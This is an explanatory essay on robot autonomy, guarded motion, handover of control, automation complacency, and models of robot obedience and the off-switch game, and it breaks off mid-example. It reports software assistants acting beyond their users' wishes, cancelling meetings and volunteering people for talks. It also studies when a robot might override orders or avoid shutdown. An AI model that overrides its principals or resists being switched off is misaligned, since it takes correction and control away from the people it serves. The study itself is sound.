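A short calculation shows why the software needs to be on the robot. If a robot travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a, and takes a time τ to begin braking, it stops after

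distance = vτ + v² / 2a

A robot moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels half a metre after braking starts. If onboard software reacts in a tenth of a second, the robot stops within 0.6 metres. If a remote operator takes a second and a half to react, including the video delay, it travels 2 metres. With these illustrative figures, the software can stop the robot before it hits something that appears between 0.6 and 2 metres ahead, but even a careful operator cannot.

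Operators also drive robots into obstacles they cannot see. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes how another team's robot flipped over in the Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots, because its operator reversed without knowing there were boulders behind it. A rear sensor and guarded motion would probably have prevented this. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a comparison based on 16 search-and-rescue missions, one operator acknowledged that robots might have entered dangerous positions without the operator noticing. But an operator also described a fully autonomous run in which a robot got into difficulties that a person would have stepped in to resolve.

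Murphy and Woods thought guarded motion had not spread further mainly because of cost. Guarded motion requires extra sensors, and customers tend to be too confident that nothing unusual will happen.

### When the link fails

In 2009, Murphy and Woods complained that designers did not yet routinely build in rules such as "return to home if signal lost". Nobody can predict exactly when a radio link will drop, but it almost certainly will at some point, so Murphy and Woods held designers responsible for what the robot does next.

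The possible responses require very different amounts of autonomy. Stopping needs little more than brakes and a timer. To retrace its route, a robot needs a record of where it has been and the ability to drive without help. To find a new way out, it also needs a map and some means of judging whether a route is safe.

European law focuses on danger to people. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, a machine must not create a hazardous situation when its power supply or network connection is interrupted, fluctuates or is restored (Annex III, section 1.2.6). The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command, and its protective devices must either keep working or stop it.

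A robot that loses its connection and stands still in an empty corridor would satisfy this rule, even if nobody ever recovered it. Murphy and Woods also want the robot to survive and return to someone's control. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so it does not cover many of the bomb-disposal robots they had in mind.

Quince, probably the best-known robot to lose its connection, was a tracked machine that Japanese engineers adapted to survey the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. According to maxon, a motor manufacturer, the operator chose Quince's direction and the robot automatically positioned its swivelling tracks, or flippers, on surfaces such as stairs. This gave it autonomy in climbing, which its survey work required, but it depended on a person to decide where to go. Radio did not reach it inside the building,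 so it trailed a communication cable.

On 20 October 2011, the robot Quince completed its primary task, a survey on the fifth floor of Unit 2, but lost communication on its way back and stopped working on the third floor (Asama, 2021, *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*). Its operators lost the robot because its cable had snagged, according to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*.

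It is less clear that more autonomy would have saved Quince. The robot ran on a battery, so a broken connection did not cut its power, and if it had been able to retrace its route, it might have started back downstairs. But it would have been dragging a snagged cable down the stairs of a wrecked building with nobody watching. The engineers instead chose automatic cable winding, a backup radio and easier controls, which *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016), a presentation by an engineer at the plant's owner, lists as the lessons from Quince.

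Other lessons from Fukushima favour better equipment and operator support. Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, attributes the loss of robots there directly to communication failures, operator mistakes and radiation damage. His remedies include training and a virtual overhead view that software assembles from four cameras on the robot. In a radiation test, the first camera failed after 23 minutes, and the software kept producing a view from the others. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* reports that operators worked in five pairs of gloves and a bulky mask, and that they advised sending robots in pairs so that one could relay the other's signal or help it when it got stuck. Quince is therefore good evidence that designers must plan for a lost connection, but only weak evidence that the robot should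 navigate back on its own.

### Falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency, produced more direct evidence. At a mock disaster site, each team had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, such as driving a car, opening a door and cutting into a wall with a drill. Operators controlled the robot from out of sight, over a connection that had high bandwidth only some of the time.

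Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people physically rescued the robot. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows one leaking hydraulic fluid after it fell while getting out of the car. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that robots were the problem, but came away thinking that operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures, and that robots needed ways to survive their operators' mistakes.

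*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a run in which an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the team's interface had no guarded motion or other protection against dangerous commands. The team proposed that the robot detect unexpected situations and pause by itself.

Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, had already built something like this. In Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, the central idea is the capture point, the spot on the ground where a moving robot would have to place its support to come to rest. The team added a correction for outside forces:

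corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here c is the point directly below the robot's centre of mass, v is the horizontal velocity of the centre of mass, z is its height, and g is gravitational acceleration. Δ is the shift caused by a steady push, plus any error in the estimated position of the centre of mass. For a centre of mass 1 metre up, √(z/g) is about 0.32 seconds, so a drift of 10 centimetres per second moves the capture point about 3 centimetres. A steady push of 75 newtons on a 150-kilogram robot would move it another 5 centimetres.

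While the robot used its arms, the software checked that this point stayed within a safe area between and under its feet. If the point left the area, the software cancelled the movement and froze the robot but kept its balance control running. In the team's second run, a forearm failed mechanically as the robot began to cut, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The robot froze, which gave the operator time to recover it.

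The team credits the software with preventing two falls in the finals, and theirs was the only robot to attempt every task without a fall or a reset. The team's decision to go slowly, at four seconds a step, also helped because it made it easier to pause and recover. Still, the incident with the drill illustrates what Murphy and Woods meant. The robot protected itself long enough to hand control to a person, without having to work out what to do next.

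Some falls had causes other than too little autonomy. Atkeson and colleagues also list hardware faults, as well as software errors that three teams had missed despite extensive testing. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs with a humanoid meant to deal with bombs. Ten runs ended in falls, and four more ended with the robot stuck in a walking position. Incorrect force readings accounted for six of the 14 failures, and a reflex that relied on the same readings might have failed too.

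The 2015 contest is also a poor guide to current robots. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) comes from the group that placed second in it by directly teleoperating its robot. The group's newer humanoid gets through doors and does sorting tasks automatically in tens of seconds, with little operator attention.

### Whom to answer, and when to refuse

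The second law adds abilities for dealing with other people. Murphy and Woods ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting someone or should also acknowledge them, perhaps by saying "excuse me". They would have a robot ignore a hacker, but if a person makes a request beyond their authority, the robot would ask them to have a superior confirm it. The medicine cabinet, for example, might move aside when a porter asks but open a drawer only for a nurse with the right badge.

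A badge reader is a cheap way to recognise a person's role, but doing so from appearance and behaviour is far harder, and Murphy and Woods acknowledge that it needs a great deal of research. They think a robot's ability to respond to people according to their roles may matter more to those people than its autonomy does. For example, a robot that follows a fixed list of points still has to respond to the people it meets.

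Sometimes a robot should refuse the person in charge. Murphy and Woods give the example of an aircraft whose software keeps it within safe flight limits. When events move too fast for human reactions, the pilot may be unable to override some of the software's commands. This goes further than guarded motion, which gives way to an explicit order. Murphy and Woods accept that a person in a given role will not always have complete control, and conclude that designers should decide in advance which situations call for control to change hands, and in which direction.

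### How to hand over a decision

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) develops a method for doing this. The researchers studied software assistants, not robots. For more than six months, each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had an assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations.

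The first version learned from its user which decisions to take alone and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had it act alone if no answer came within five minutes. This helped, but it also led to some serious mistakes:

- One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from a few examples.
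- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an assistant should plan a whole sequence of steps before it hands over a decision. They write H for giving the decision to a human, A for letting the assistant decide, and D for changing the deadline, which gains time but has drawbacks. H(5)A means asking the person, waiting up to five minutes, and then deciding alone if there is no answer. ADH means trying to decide alone, postponing the deadline if that fails, and then asking the person.

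To compare sequences, they calculate the expected value of each. If the assistant asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the value is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [Q_A − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the person's decision and the assistant's, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first term covers cases where an answer arrives in time, and the second covers cases where no answer arrives in time and the assistant decides.

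Suppose a blocked corridor leaves the delivery robot with only one detour. The desk's decision is worth 10 points and the robot's own is worth 6. The desk has a 60 per cent chance of answering in each five-minute period, and for simplicity, answers arrive only at the end of a period. Waiting reduces the value of either decision by a total of 1 point after five minutes, 4 after ten, and 12 from fifteen onwards. Under H(5)A, the robot asks the desk and decides for itself if it has no answer after five minutes, which is worth 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 7.4.

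The robot can also warn the ward that the medicines will be late. The warning carries a penalty of half a point but reduces the penalty for the second five minutes from 3 points to 1. The table compares four strategies, first with these figures and then for a robot whose own decision is worth nothing, perhaps because it cannot tell whether the detour crosses a sterile area.

| Strategy | Robot's decision worth 6 | Robot's decision worth 0 |
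|---|---|---|
| Act alone (A) | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | 6.52 | 6.52 |
| Ask, then act after five minutes (H(5)A) | 7.40 | 5.00 |
| Ask, warn the ward, keep asking for five more minutes, then act (H(5)DH(5)A) | 7.76 | 6.80 |

The five-minute limit is better than waiting indefinitely only if the robot decides fairly well. Scerri and colleagues explained the assistants' mistakes in the same way. In their model, a fixed time limit worked well when the assistant's judgement was about as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's was ten times better.

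They also show that the assistant should take back a decision from the person once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. Postponing the deadline helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, so the best strategy changed when they left the room.

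A later version of the assistant recalculated its strategy as circumstances changed. It made many thousands of these decisions over several months, and its designers judged them consistently sensible. But they were assessing their own system, in an office where the worst result was usually a wasted meeting. Some users still wanted firm limits, so the designers let them forbid particular actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves.

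A robot may also be unable to wait safely. An assistant can leave a question on a screen for an hour, but a robot that is falling over has no time to ask. When the WPI-CMU robot froze with its drill in the wall, it gained time for a person to decide, which is the physical equivalent of D in these strategies. A smooth transfer of control therefore depends on the reflexes that protect the robot. It also depends on how well the person performs after taking over, which is often worse than designers expect.

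### A safer handover needs a more capable robot

Murphy and Woods noted the irony that their laws require more capable robots even though the laws shift responsibility from robots to people. To hand a decision over to a person well, the delivery robot has to estimate how good its own decision would be, who is likely to respond, how much harm a delay would do, and where it can wait without getting in the way. The robot doesn't need these abilities to deliver medicines when nothing goes wrong.

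Some abilities conflict with the minimal-autonomy principle much more than others. Guarded motion adds sensors and software that someone must test, but it only prevents movements the robot would otherwise make. Freezing is similar, provided the robot can stand still safely. A defender of minimal autonomy has little reason to object to either ability and could describe both as limits on the robot.

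Letting a robot decide when to take control back is harder to reconcile with the principle, because the robot can then act without an answer from a person. A strategy that always ends by deferring to a person avoids this, but the robot may wait indefinitely. Testing is also a problem. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend mathematical proof where physical tests fall short. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that proof would have caught much in 2015, because its assumptions often leave out what goes wrong in the real world. Arahata tentatively suggests that introducing robots for limited purposes may be better.

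Returning to base is the hardest case. A robot that drives home after losing its connection is moving when its remote operator cannot tell it to stop. In a hospital, where someone can walk to the robot in a few minutes, parking against the nearest wall is probably enough. At Fukushima, parking would still have left Quince stranded on the third floor, where radiation kept people away.

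## Does more autonomy leave people with less control?

Handing control to a person helps only if the person can use it. Many engineers think autonomy makes this harder, because each decision a robot makes alone leaves people less able to predict, direct, correct and stop it. Those four abilities make up controllability, and most experiments measure only part of it. Researchers usually test how well people recover after a machine fails, how well they understood it beforehand, or how much in control they felt. More autonomy can reduce one of these without affecting the others, so whether an experiment finds a loss of control depends largely on which one it measured.

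### Leaving people the hard parts

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave operators to monitor the system and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. If the system fails, the operator must take over a process that is already going wrong, with skills that have faded through lack of use. Bainbridge added that even a well-motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

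Automation also tends to make easy work easier and hard work harder. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) gives the example of airline pilots, who can have too little to do while cruising on autopilot and too much during take-off and landing. Similarly, a person supervising a hospital's delivery robot has nothing to do while the corridors are clear, but has to step in when the robot gets stuck, perhaps because a bed, a closed fire door and a full lift all block its way at once.

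Mica Endsley, an engineer, studied what supervisors like this miss. She used the term situation awareness for noticing what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a program that helped with a navigation task, then made it fail. People who had been passively following the program understood the situation less well and were slower to decide what to do without it. MITRE, an American research organisation, reports that people in this experiment gave the highest proportion of correct responses under manual control and the lowest under full automation. The experiment could not test Bainbridge's other worry, that skills fade, because a laboratory session is too short for that to happen.

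Endsley later called the general problem the "automation conundrum." As *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* explains it, the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely a supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively.

Endsley and David Kaber also looked for an intermediate level of automation, using a ten-level scale different from Sheridan and Verplank's. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, they found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels. Manual control was bad for performance and workload, while high levels of automation left people less able to recover from failures. In one of the best arrangements, the person and the machine shared monitoring and planning, and the person made the final choice.

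### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two other researchers combined 18 experiments to see whether more automation makes failures worse. They expected more automation to improve performance while everything works but cause a larger drop when it fails, a pattern they called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that people who take back control after a failure can be slower or less accurate than if they had worked unaided throughout.

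Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted one system as more automated than another if it did more within a given stage of the work, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action. They then ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones. If no two systems have the same degree of automation,

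τ = (C − D) / √(N(N − T))

Among the N pairs of systems, the more automated system scored higher in C pairs and lower in D pairs, and the scores did not differ significantly in T pairs. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people recover worst with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Then N = 3, C = 0, D = 2 and T = 1, so τ is −2/√6, or about −0.82.

The table gives the average across experiments. Each p is the probability that the average would be at least this far from zero in the expected direction if automation made no difference.

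| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| A second task, while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit to routine performance is much better established than the costs. People reported less workload with more automation in six experiments, more in two and no difference in four. Awareness fell in five experiments but rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. τ compares only rankings, so it doesn't measure how large the effects were. It would be the same whether a person recovered one second or one minute more slowly with each step of automation.

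At least two of the 18 experiments concerned robots. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm. With each increase in automation, routine performance improved, while workload and awareness fell. Kaber, Endsley and a colleague used a simulated remote-controlled robot and found weaker results in the same direction (τ = −0.41 for recovery and −0.63 for awareness).

The researchers drew their most specific conclusion from six experiments in which some systems only informed people while others also recommended or chose actions. The average τ rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. They suggested that choosing an action forces people to keep track of what is happening, so they lose track when a machine chooses for them. This seems plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and Onnasch and one of her co-authors had worked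 on both. The −0.90 average is therefore much weaker evidence than an average over six experiments would be.

They also disputed the idea that intermediate automation is best. In their results, every increase in automation seemed to carry some extra risk when the automation failed, so no level brought benefits without added risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failures matters a great deal.

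A larger drop after each failure can still be worth accepting if failures become rare enough. The total cost is roughly

expected loss = number of failures × loss per failure

Suppose one version of the delivery robot needs rescuing 60 times a month, and each rescue takes 4 minutes because staff follow the robot closely. A more autonomous version needs rescuing 10 times a month, but each rescue takes 7 minutes because staff have lost track of it. Total rescue time falls from 240 minutes a month to 70, even though each rescue takes longer. The hospital might still prefer the first version if a stuck robot could block the lift during a cardiac arrest, when 3 extra minutes could matter more than the monthly total.

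### Nuclear crews and a valve

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel work outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, with airline pilots, worsened it in another, and had no effect in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery after a failure, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence of it in complex work.

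In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the lumberjack effect in licensed crews, using a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with a failure.

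Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system itself kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.
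- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect on recovery.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve seems the most serious. When a bed blocks the delivery robot's corridor, the robot can report the bed, its position and the routes still open, so more automation will probably help the person at the desk. But when the robot's scanner misreads a glass door as open space, the person has to notice that the robot is wrong. The crews faced a problem like the blocked corridor. Their results are good evidence that professionals do not lose track of a plant merely because software is running a procedure, but they provide little evidence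 about what happens when the software runs it wrongly.

As a possible remedy, the same two researchers tried showing operators more clearly what the automation was doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but that they could not reproduce the benefit when it carried out the steps of a procedure. A delivery robot that plans and carries out a whole trip is closer to the second case, so a good display may not be enough to keep its supervisor ready.

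### Driving a robot with help

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) describes an experiment in which people could change how much autonomy a robot had while it worked. Twenty people operated a simulated wheeled robot, which had to find a victim in a disaster area 24 metres across and return. They could steer it with a joystick or click on a destination and let it drive itself. Only the operator could switch between the two modes for ten of the participants, while for the other ten the robot could also switch if it was making poor progress.

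After 20 to 25 minutes of training, each person made the trip five times. On every trip, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds, which made autonomous driving less accurate. At another point, they distracted the operator for 30 seconds with puzzles about rotated shapes, which the operator had to prioritize over the robot.

Letting the robot switch modes did no detectable harm. Average trip time fell from 291 seconds to 280 when only the operator could switch, and from 292 to 282 when both could. The number of collisions did not differ significantly either. But with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

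All the collisions happened while people were steering by hand, although the robot drove itself for most of each trip. This is limited evidence for autonomy, because the averages imply only about seven collisions in the 40 first and last trips, and people may have taken over at the most difficult moments. It does at least show that directly controlling every movement does not guarantee good control of the outcome.

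Participants also improved with practice. One of the experimenters, who knew the robot well, completed the trip in 273 seconds in one arrangement and 272 in the other. By their fifth trip, the participants had closed roughly half to three-fifths of their original gap with this expert, and they were still improving after about an hour and a quarter. The expert let the robot drive itself for about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent among the participants on their last trip. This is only one expert, but the difference suggests that people need skill to judge when to take over as well as to steer. The experiment was also a rather easy test of recovery, because the participants knew that the disturbances were coming.

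### Feeling in control at home

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people how much in control they would feel with four versions of a household robot. The first was fully autonomous and could start some tasks without a command. The user taught the second by demonstration, and it then worked alone. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth. The 21 participants watched a short video of the robot and read a description of each version, then answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

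The researchers fitted a model to the answers:

agency = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00P + 0.98(A × P) + 1.25T

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, P is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and T is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Each is otherwise 0. Without trust, the model gives these ratings:

| Who programs or operates the robot | Robot acts autonomously | Person steers the robot |
|---|---|---|
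| The user | 2.50 | 3.37 |
| A third party | 1.48 | 1.37 |

Autonomy lowered users' ratings of how much control they felt by 0.87 when they were in charge of the robot, but hardly changed them when someone else was. People felt about as little control over a robot steered remotely by a professional they didn't know as over one that ran on its manufacturer's program. If they fully trusted the professional, the rating for the remotely steered robot rose to 2.62, slightly above the rating for the robot they had taught themselves. Yang and colleagues concluded that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves.

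The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of programming. As described, the robot that learned from the user also let the user take over with a controller, but the fully autonomous robot did not. Some of the difference between 2.50 and 1.48 may therefore come from the ability to intervene. All the participants were aged 18 to 34, and none used a real robot for the study.

Participants' preferences depended on the risk. They mostly favoured the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. They preferred to steer the robot themselves for feeding a dog or playing a board game with their sick mother, partly because they wanted a person to be involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

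However, people who choose the joystick may not be good at using it, and some participants worried that they would steer badly. The ratings also varied a great deal even though all four robots had the same on-off switch, which was the only way to turn them off. Yang and colleagues also cite a grasping experiment by Collier and colleagues in which more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced the user's sense of agency. Someone whose robot picks up the right cup on the first attempt may have more control over getting a drink but feel less control over the arm.

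### One scale or two?

All these experiments compare more automation with less. Some researchers think this comparison is itself a mistake, because a single scale implies that a person must lose whatever a machine gains. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson made this argument in "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013). The myths they listed include the ideas that autonomy has only one dimension and that a more capable machine simply replaces a person in the same work.

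Bradshaw and his colleagues instead placed machines on two dimensions: self-sufficiency, or the ability to work without help, and self-directedness, or the freedom to act without outside control. A machine with little of either is a burden on its operator. More freedom than ability can lead people to trust a machine too much, while a machine with more ability than freedom is underused. Even a machine with plenty of both can be hard for people to understand. This last problem is close to the worry that autonomy leaves people with less control, but better communication between the machine and people might reduce it without taking any ability away.

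In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a model with computer automation on one axis and human control on the other. An airbag has high automation and no human control when it deploys, because nobody could react in time. A piano has high human control and almost no automation. A digital camera can have a lot of both, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for this combination where they could.

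Kim and colleagues reached a similar position in their taxonomy of robot autonomy. They treat how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs as separate from how far the robot itself pursues a goal. A remotely steered robot and a swarm of drones can both need a lot of human involvement, but the drones also do a lot themselves. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator but pursues no goal. Neither the swarm nor the wandering robot fits on a scale where the robot does more exactly as the person does less.

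Some industries have found a single scale of automation awkward. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the American aviation regulator on airlines that had defined rigid levels of automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not form a single sequence from less to more automation.

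This argument shows that autonomy does not have to reduce control, but not how often it does. The two could be separate but still related, just as height and weight are separate measurements but taller people usually weigh more. A photographer can have high automation and high control partly because the picture appears at once and is easy to retake. When a robot takes a cabinet of opioids to the wrong ward, the mistake is not immediately visible or easy to correct. Whether a design can combine high autonomy with high control depends on the task and has to be tested by experiment.

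### When a person can still take over

The experiments on failures suggest that losing awareness matters most when there is no time to regain it. A person can take over safely if

time before harm ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the delivery robot gets stuck and parks in an alcove, and the ward does not need the medicines for another 20 minutes. If the person at the desk takes 1 minute to notice, 3 to work out what has happened and 2 to free the robot, they still have 14 minutes to spare. If the robot is instead heading for a patient 3 metres away at 1 metre per second, the person has 3 seconds. More attentive supervision would not help much then, so the robot needs its own means of stopping. A robot that stops without being told to can leave a person with more control, as happened when the robot at the DARPA Robotics Challenge froze with its drill in the wall.

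How much control people keep also depends on what else they are doing. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated when they turned to other tasks. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed, still has to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets the driver look away. For partly automated cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving. A hospital that buys a robot to free its staff for other work should expect them to stop watching it, and should not rely on them to spot a mistake within seconds.

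If the robot asks for approval before each detour, staff still choose its actions, as Onnasch's group recommended, but this takes some of the time the robot was meant to save. Staff who have approved 200 sensible detours may also approve the next one without checking it. The hospital could instead have staff set rules in advance, such as which corridors the robot may use at night, and steer it by hand for one delivery a week to stay in practice. Neither measure reduces what the robot can do. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that staff would also feel more in control of a robot whose rules they had written.

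The trade-off is hardest to remove when the robot is wrong but has detected no fault. If its map shows the wrong ward on the third floor, it will drive there and report a normal delivery, so the person at the desk will have no reason to check. Better driving skills would not fix this, and the robot's long record of correct deliveries would make people less likely to check. A nurse who has to confirm the ward before the drawer opens could still catch the mistake, even if nobody watched the trip.

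## Should a robot ever override an order or resist being switched off?

A nurse who checks the ward before the drawer opens may mistakenly send the robot away from the right ward. The robot can then either obey and deliver late or refuse and overrule a member of staff. Neither guarded motion nor Murphy and Woods's third law settles what a robot should do with an order that is safe to carry out but looks wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built two mathematical models of this problem, one about orders in general and one about the off switch.

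### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who gives a robot one order at each step. The robot can follow the order or do something else. Both try to earn the same reward, a score for how well an action serves the person's preferences. The person knows those preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person sometimes makes mistakes, so an order may not be the best way to get what the person wants.

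Two quantities describe how the robot behaves:

obedience = P(the robot does what the person ordered)

autonomy advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero, and any advantage has to come from orders the robot disobeyed.

Disobeying orders does not always help, though. Suppose the delivery robot receives 100 route orders from the desk. Ninety give the best available route, and the other 10 waste five minutes each. A robot that overrides only the 10 bad orders has an obedience of 0.9 and saves an average of half a minute per order. If it also overrides 5 of the good orders and loses twelve minutes each time, its obedience drops to 0.85 and it loses more time than it saves.

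Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then picks whichever action that estimate favours. On average, it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person is rational, meaning that every order is the best one available. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns to recognise them and obeys only the correct orders.

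How fast it learns depends on how the person errs. The model assumes that people make small mistakes more often than large ones, so that the probability of giving an order is proportional to

exp(value of the order / β)

A larger β means a more error-prone person. Milli and colleagues used β = 2 in most of their simulations. At that setting, a person choosing between two routes would pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time if the routes differed by 2 points, and over 99 per cent of the time if they differed by 10. Robots eventually gained more from correcting a more error-prone person, but they took longer to do so because that person's orders were weaker evidence of what the person wanted.

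### When the robot misunderstands what people want

The proof assumes that the robot has the right list of things the person might care about and only has to work out how much each one matters. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list. A robot whose list left something out was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant items was more obedient than it needed to be, but still reached the maximum advantage eventually.

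Suppose the delivery robot scores routes by travel time and battery use, and someone at the desk orders a long detour around a ward with an infection outbreak. If the robot assumes that less time and less battery use are better, no weighting of the two makes the detour the best route, so it will treat the order as a mistake each time it receives it. If the designers had added a few more factors to the scoring, even useless ones such as floor colour, the robot would have had more ways to explain an odd order and would have been more likely to follow it.

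Milli and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to check whether items are missing from its list. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are, and calculates how often an estimate based on a single order would lead it to choose the action just ordered. With a suitable method of estimation, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, something is probably missing from the list, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot earned more than an unchecked one when items were missing, and just as much when none were.

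Another advantage of picking the preferences that make the person's orders most likely is that the robot takes the same actions even if its designers have misjudged how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best robot lacks this protection, so a designer might reasonably prefer this method, even though it is inferior in theory.

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. They relied on proofs and on simulations with randomly generated preferences, and no people took part. Still, the advice seems right for a hospital, where staff give orders for many reasons that nobody would think to list. The model also doesn't let the robot ask about a strange order, which is the most obvious response.

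### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can ask a person before acting. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, without consulting the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off has a value of zero, however it happens. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure whether this action is good.

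Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery robot finds its corridor closed and could cut through another ward. There is a 70 per cent chance that this is fine, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that the ward is in isolation, which would be worth −20. If the robot simply goes ahead, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it asks someone who always judges correctly, that person will allow the good short cut and stop the bad one:

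0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

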